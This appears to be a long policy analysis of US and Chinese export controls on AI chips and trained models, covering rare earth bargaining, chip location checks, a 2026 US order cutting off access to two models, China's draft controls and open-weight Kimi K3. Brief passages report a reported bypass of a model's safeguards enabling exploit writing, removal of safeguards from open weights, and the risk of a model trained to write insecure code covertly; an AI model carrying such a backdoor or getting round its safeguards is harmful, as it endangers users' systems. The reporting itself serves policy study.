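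But the rule also gives up some leverage. American officials can end a rental within hours, while a chip already in Shenzhen keeps working whatever Washington does. Renting therefore keeps Chinese developers more dependent than selling does. Yet for most of 2026, American policy came closer to favouring sales. Under BIS's January rule, a Chinese company could hope for a licence to receive H200s in China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia faced a presumption of denial. The November rule makes sense as a way to deny China computing power, but less sense as a way to bargain, unless BIS grants licences that it can later withdraw.

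### Measures traded for rare earths

China's control of rare earths has made some American export controls hard to keep. In late May 2025, while magnets were scarce, BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after China agreed to release magnets. The government also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then said in July that it would allow them again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the trade deal over magnets, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied hard for the change.

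Washington soon tried a much wider measure, the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries of Entity List firms. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule added listed owners' stakes together, so it covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 20 percent by another. China answered with its October rules on rare earths, and Trump also threatened new export controls on "any critical software". The Busan truce then put both sides' rules on hold.

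BIS has since extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027, when China's pause on its October rules is also due to end. BIS has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

These reversals support the premise that a state has to take its own dependences into account, but only for some controls. Washington gave up only recent measures, which it could suspend without rebuilding anything. The older controls on chipmaking machines, memory and the most advanced accelerators stayed in place throughout the bargaining. China may not have pressed hard for their removal, or Washington may have valued them more than a steady supply of magnets.

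The remote-access rule is a more recent test. The day after BIS released it, China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Washington kept the rule. A week later, China still extended the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but only until late January.

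Beijing had reasons to delay retaliation. Trump and Xi had just met in Shenzhen, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China should hold off on new rare earth controls because they would wreck the truce. She thought Trump was more favourable to China than others in his government. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed its release, an unusual statement that suggests a dispute with Lutnick's Commerce Department. Retaliation might have strengthened the officials behind the rule. China may therefore be saving its leverage for January, when both truces expire.

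China can also retaliate against companies that comply with US chip controls. When BIS issued guidance in May 2025 against the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A company with business in both countries could face penalties whether or not it followed the guidance.

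### Sell or deny

American officials disagree about whether to sell China any advanced AI chips at all. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips, and that using them keeps those developers dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. They say a ban would send the developers' money to Huawei, which would use it to improve. Huang said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Trump also said in November 2026 that if the United States doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

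Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, so every accelerator sold helps them catch up. They also expect Beijing to fund Huawei whatever Washington does. On this view, the United States would supply chips while China needs them and still lose the market once Chinese chips were good enough.

#### What happened to the H20 and H200

In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying it. Nvidia ended production, leaving about 700,000 chips for Chinese customers unfinished, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

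The H200 is an estimated six times as powerful as the H20, or about that, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025). In December 2025 Trump said the United States would allow sales to China in return for a 25 percent fee, which would be $6,750 on a $27,000 chip. For such sales, BIS capped a chip's TPP at 21,000 and its memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test samples. Washington's reasoning was partly that controlled sales of an older chip could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

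Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s. But in January 2026 Chinese customs officers said the chips could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. One person familiar with the instructions called this "basically a ban for now", according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Beijing later approved about 10,000 each for several large internet companies. CNA reported that total approvals might stay below 200,000, and that officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for running finished models. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

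Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Even if all of that revenue came from H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia would have sold only about 89,000 of them.

#### Which premises survive

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers want Nvidia chips, and the orders and black-market prices leave little doubt that they are right. Most of these developers still train with CUDA, although Business Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model on Huawei's chips.

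The argument for selling AI chips to China is weakest in assuming that sales will create lasting dependence, because Beijing decides how many chips come in and can therefore limit how dependent Chinese developers become. By allowing the H200 mainly for training, it can get the computing power that Chinese chips are worst at providing while keeping much of the market for Huawei.

The claim that sales take customers from Huawei also depends on whether Huawei has chips to spare. Suppose Huawei can make 800,000 accelerators a year, Chinese companies want 2 million, and Nvidia sells them 600,000. Chinese developers get 600,000 more chips, while Huawei still sells everything it makes and loses little except the chance to raise its prices. If Huawei could make 2 million, each Nvidia sale might replace a Huawei sale. Huawei is short of memory and has been raising prices, which suggests it is now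 much closer to the first situation. Sales in 2026 would therefore have done more to relieve China's chip shortage than to hold back Huawei. That could change if China solves its memory shortage.

Opponents of sales also face a difficulty, because selling chips does little to help Chinese AI if Beijing admits only a few. Their case is strong only if Beijing changes its mind, as it easily could. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have more than a third of the raw computing power that the Institute for Progress expected China to have by the end of 2026.

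The supporters' argument may apply better to weaker chips. In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. These cards need no special deal, and they also run CUDA while giving developers less power than the best accelerators. But 3 million of them would still provide a great deal of computing power, and Beijing could discourage those purchases too.

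If the aim is to slow Chinese AI, the evidence on balance favours denying China chips while it is short of them. Selling it older chips can still bring in revenue and help to avoid conflict. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. By then Huawei may have better chips of its own, in which case selling Blackwell chips would create less dependence than it would today.

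### Location checks

Smuggling has led American officials and lawmakers to look for ways to locate chips after they are sold. In December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location.

One method relies on the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

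maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a server in Singapore gets the answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres and could be in southern Malaysia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster. The secret key prevents another chip from answering in its place.

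Such checks could save BIS a lot of work, since it has few inspectors and no complete list of where the chips are. The checks cannot detect remote use, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Shenzhen were renting it.

The technique only reports a location, but buyers may fear that it could also be used to turn the chip off. It would act as a remote off-switch if the chip stopped working whenever it failed to get a fresh approval. Buyers usually cannot inspect all the code that controls a chip, and an update could add such a switch later. European governments have the same worry about updates to Huawei's network equipment.

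China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or off-switches. Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so it is hard to know how much it feared sabotage. Such fears can still reduce sales in third countries, where governments may see an American off-switch as another way of depending on the United States. An off-switch would give Washington power it now lacks over chips already sold abroad, but it would also give foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

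When BIS asked in 2023 for ideas on controls built into chips, the chip industry's response was "pretty lukewarm", Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told ChinaTalk. Buyers would worry less about a system that outside experts could inspect and that could not disable the chip, but such a system would also give Washington less power over a chip that reached a country it was barred from.

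### Chips in return for removing Chinese equipment

The United States also uses its chips to influence what other countries buy from China. The clearest case is G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company.

The Emirates have since gained much easier access. In July 2026 BIS approved the government and certain companies there to receive AI chips without a licence, citing military cooperation and efforts to stop the misuse of American technology. The Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States. Under the November rule most other transfers to the Emirates need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's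 *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Removing Chinese equipment can serve two purposes. It can make American technology harder for China to reach through the buyer's network, and it can take customers from a Chinese competitor. Critics accuse Beijing of using control of one product to shape a buyer's other choices, and the second purpose is hard to distinguish from that.

Whether a country will agree to remove Chinese equipment in exchange for American chips depends on the cost of replacing it. Suppose access to the chips is worth $3 billion to a country. It might pay $500 million to replace Huawei servers in its data centres, but it would refuse to spend $5 billion replacing its mobile networks. The condition is cheapest to meet before a country has bought much Chinese AI equipment. Huawei has few accelerators to export now, so most countries would give up little by agreeing not to buy them. If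 Chinese chips become plentiful, Washington will have to offer more for the same commitment.

Buyers also have to trust that the United States will keep supplying chips. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 allies buy almost freely while limiting most other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Four months later, Washington announced that it would not enforce the rule. Brazil and four South-East Asian countries then came under new licensing requirements in November 2026. Days later, according to WGCU, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad at all. A government that has just removed its Huawei equipment has good reason to worry about such changes, because it has also given up its most obvious alternative.

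## How dependence shapes controls on trained models

A government can withhold physical goods such as chips and magnets by stopping shipments, but its power to withhold a trained model depends mostly on who has a copy of the weights.

### Remote access and downloaded copies

Most customers of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic never receive the model weights. Their software usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which the developer can shut off within minutes. Customers cannot prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling, because the model generates each answer only when their software sends a request.

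A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after any ban, and storing the copy is cheap. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model is much more expensive, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. That many Nvidia H200s would cost $1.7 million, before servers and electricity, at the $27,000 each that Chinese companies agreed to pay. A user of a free Chinese model may therefore still depend on American chips.

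The supplier's government can still hold back future versions and technical support. This gives it a little extra power over developers who have built and tested their software around one family of models, because they will tend to want the next version. But the old version keeps working, and it becomes easier for rivals to match. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study, cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could train an equally good model after two years with an eighth of the original computing power.

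| Premise | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot replace it quickly | True only if it is well ahead of its rivals | Buyers do not have to replace it |
| The government can make the firm withhold it | Yes, within minutes | Only new versions and support |
| Withholding hurts the buyer more than the seller | Possible, if the government can cut off selected users | Little harm at first, more as better models appear |
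| The threat wins concessions | Plausible but untested | Unlikely, except over future versions |

Woodward and Rogoyski report that all 50 top-ranked models come from the United States and China, which together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such systems. But a customer that loses one American model can often switch to another after retesting whatever relied on the first. Cutting off a single model therefore gives a government the most leverage when no other model can do the same work.

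### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the United States used export controls for the first time to stop access to a running model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company it needs a licence without changing the published rules. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the company's Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

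Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

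Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Users abroad regained Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

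#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of BIS's regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Using the second power to cover every foreigner in every country was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown. BIS had also said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

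#### What the order showed

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning, some in the middle of a task. This included users who reached the models through the big cloud platforms. The department had published no criteria for allies to meet, and the first letter exempted no ally. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

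The order, which took only a letter, is strong evidence that a government can make a firm withhold a model, but weaker evidence that doing so causes serious harm. The models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and customers could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model instead. Woodward and Rogoyski's description of the order as the closing of a chokepoint overstates its effect on most business tasks. It fits better for security teams that needed the strongest available model to find flaws in their own software.

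Washington demanded nothing from its allies, so the order is no test of whether such pressure wins concessions. It would also have been a poor threat, because using it to pressure France would have cut off American customers too. Developers could avoid this by checking who their users are, and the exemptions of 26 June were a step towards selective access. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producer states to attach conditions to access, such as limits on the use of Chinese technology.

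A government may not need a formal order to limit access to a model. Also on 26 June, another American developer limited the launch of its new models, at the government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had already given the government.

Fear of losing access can make even allies look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Leaving American AI would be harder in one respect, because a navigation satellite works for many years, while a leading model can fall behind within months.

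### What states without leading models can do

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that hardly any other country can expect to train models that keep up with the leaders. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched a $100 million run would have to spend $1.2 billion two years later to match that run's successor.

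Britain shows how large the gap is. It has strong researchers, and Google DeepMind began in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training a leading model uses 25 to 35 times as much.

The two researchers therefore advise governments to pay for the ability to run, adapt and test models. The costs below are their rough estimates.

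| Remedy | Cost | Protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that can run open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign service | Usually needs imported chips |
| Legal control over data and the right to audit models | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | Does not secure access to models |
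| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by foreign developers | Relies on others to keep publishing good models |
| Specialists who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use a model | Specialists may move abroad |

They also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. For critical work, organisations should store the weights locally and have staff practise switching to the fallback model. Governments should seek guarantees of access, with advance consultation and published criteria for restrictions. Small states could share the cost of data centres.

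The local fallback is the most convincing part of this plan because it replaces a service that can stop within minutes with equipment that should work for years. But the fallback does not end the dependence on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The fallback may be too weak to match an attacker using the best available model, though it could handle much routine defensive work, such as checking logs and deciding which flaws to fix first.

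Guarantees are less reliable because the government that makes them can still break them. Using suppliers from both producer countries may also be difficult, because the United States has already made the United Arab Emirates limit its use of Chinese technology.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the June order may be a one-off, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. The US government has itself taken similar precautions. In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, it told national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

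### China's draft controls

China's proposed export controls mainly concern the transfer of models, not remote access to them. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports.

The draft would ban exports of some AI technologies, including tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical systems. It would also require a licence to export the core technology of leading models, which includes weights, source code and architecture, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model would be covered if it passed any one of three thresholds.

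#### Computing power, size and rank

The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations during training. A common estimate of a model's training operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. Active parameters are the ones it uses for each token, and many large Chinese models save computing power by using only a small fraction of the total. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion at a time. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would have to train it on a huge amount of text:

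10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

The largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk (2026). In October 2026 this test therefore covered no released Chinese model.

The size threshold is two trillion parameters, including inactive ones, so it does cover the Qwen model, Kimi K3 and two others. Developers can stay below it. In November the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Z.ai built it on an existing model, so it was probably not trying to avoid the rule.

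A model meets the third threshold if it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, among other things, so a popular but fairly weak model could need a licence. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and testing organisations often disagree, which makes it hard to predict which models will meet the threshold.

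Foreign competition also affects this test. In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index of general ability, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of Kimi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. If American companies release enough models that outperform a Chinese one, it could drop out of the top ten for performance and no longer need a licence on that ground.

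#### Open releases

The draft would exempt technology that is already public, so it would not affect existing copies of Kimi K3. A new open release above the thresholds would need a licence, but MOFCOM promises automatic approval. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* calls this "immediate approval upon filing". Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

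Foreigners could use restricted models through apps, websites and APIs without a licence. Installing such a model on servers abroad would require a licence, although installations on servers owned by the Chinese developer could qualify for automatic approval.

Automatic approval would still give Beijing advance notice of each release and a procedure it could later slow down. Beijing gives up little leverage by exempting remote services, because those are the easiest to cut off later. If licensing led Chinese companies to sell access instead of publishing weights, their foreign customers would become more dependent on Beijing's goodwill, whether or not it intended this.

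#### The American rule of January 2025

The Chinese draft sets the same computing threshold as the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the first US rule to put model weights under export control. The American rule covered only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The Chinese draft also covers open models, though it would approve their release automatically.

Dropping the Diffusion Rule did little to limit Washington's power, because the June order relied on a 2018 law and older regulations.

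#### Safety, secrets or leverage

MOFCOM says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The proposed ban on tools for cyberattacks fits that explanation, but the controls on chip design look more like protection of trade secrets. ChinaTalk argues that the catalogue has become a list of technologies that give China power over countries that need them. *MOFCOM's New Rules*, a second ChinaTalk article, interprets the October measures as a search for leverage beyond rare earths.

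China has used the catalogue in a dispute before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreign takeovers remain a concern. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

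Chinese leaders may not have settled on one aim. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi had called for both openness and control in the same speech, and argued that Beijing had not decided how to balance them. The draft fits that reading quite well. It would be a weak means of pressure at present, because foreign users already have good Chinese models and could turn to developers in other countries for newer ones.

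#### How developers reacted

Some companies have kept publishing. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the catalogue is only a draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and foreign licensing within a week, according to a state-affiliated social media account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

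Others have become more cautious. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the ability of their newest models to carry out cyberattacks. These changes followed the draft, but it may not have caused all of them. Alibaba, for example, can earn more when customers have to pay for access.

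The draft also gives developers a reason to publish sooner, because anything already public when the rules take effect would be exempt. A burst of open releases before the final rules would therefore be weak evidence of how open Chinese developers will be afterwards.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 1 December the law firm Yulchon said the final scope was still to come (*China Moves To Expand Export Controls*, 2026), and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. The registration requirement remains in force until a final catalogue replaces it.

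### Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

The US government was considering whether to let Americans use Chinese models at the same time as Beijing was considering how to control their export. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, making it the largest open-weight model then available. By then, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models had set off a dispute among American technology companies.

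#### How many people rely on Chinese models

Good evidence shows that many companies use open-weight models, but there is less evidence on how much they rely on Chinese ones. In a survey of founders backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their AI work on open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups and opposes broad restrictions, cited the survey in a letter to the government. The figure includes models from every country, and start-ups are not typical of American business.

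Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, but downloads are a poor measure of dependence. A downloaded copy may never be used, and a cloud company may serve thousands of customers from a single one.

#### Why the models are cheap

There is little public evidence that state subsidies explain the low prices of Chinese models. The price of running an open-weight model on an American company's servers has to cover that company's chips and electricity, which China does not subsidise. State support could still help a Chinese developer train a model and give away the weights, or sell access to the model on its own servers below cost. Testing this would require the developers' accounts, including records of any state investment or cheap computing power they received.

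Chinese companies also develop competitive models at much lower cost than American companies do, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One disputed reason is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot says the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes. If distillation helped, American companies paid part of the development cost.

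#### Security

British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The other used a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
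| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models would have been less dangerous in ordinary use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot ban a user who runs it privately.

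These results concern what attackers could do with Kimi K3, not whether it is safe for a company that depends on it. Spying through a model is harder than spying through a Huawei network if the company runs the model on computers that cannot send data out. Sabotage is harder to rule out, because training could teach a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and inspecting the model's trillions of weights may not reveal this.

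#### Restrictions and the companies' reply

In its letter of 22 July, the Little Tech Association argued for safeguards based on what a model can do and who uses it, not on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter rules for government systems that use models operated from a hostile country, but not for American companies that run public weights themselves. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement saying that defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use, and warning against relying on a few closed models that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and argued the opposite to officials that week.

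Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models for customers.

A restriction could have a large effect even though it could not remove existing copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once developers have published weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Cloud companies are an obvious one, because few users can afford the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. A rule against hosting the model would therefore cut off many of its American users but do little to stop foreign attackers.

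Open-weight models largely protect a company from being cut off by a foreign supplier, because the company can keep running its own copy on its own computers. Supporters of open weights argue that a downloadable model is the safest kind of foreign dependence. Their argument is weaker on sabotage, and having a copy of one version does not guarantee access to future ones.

Washington may have more influence than Beijing over those versions. Moonshot trains its models largely on rented computing power abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 restricts. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all of it could double the time between major releases to a year or more, and delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Z.ai's next flagship model is also late, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

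According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocking distillation to slow smaller updates first, and limits on computing power to mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. A European company that relies on Kimi can therefore keep the version it has, but its next upgrade may depend on decisions in both Washington and Beijing.
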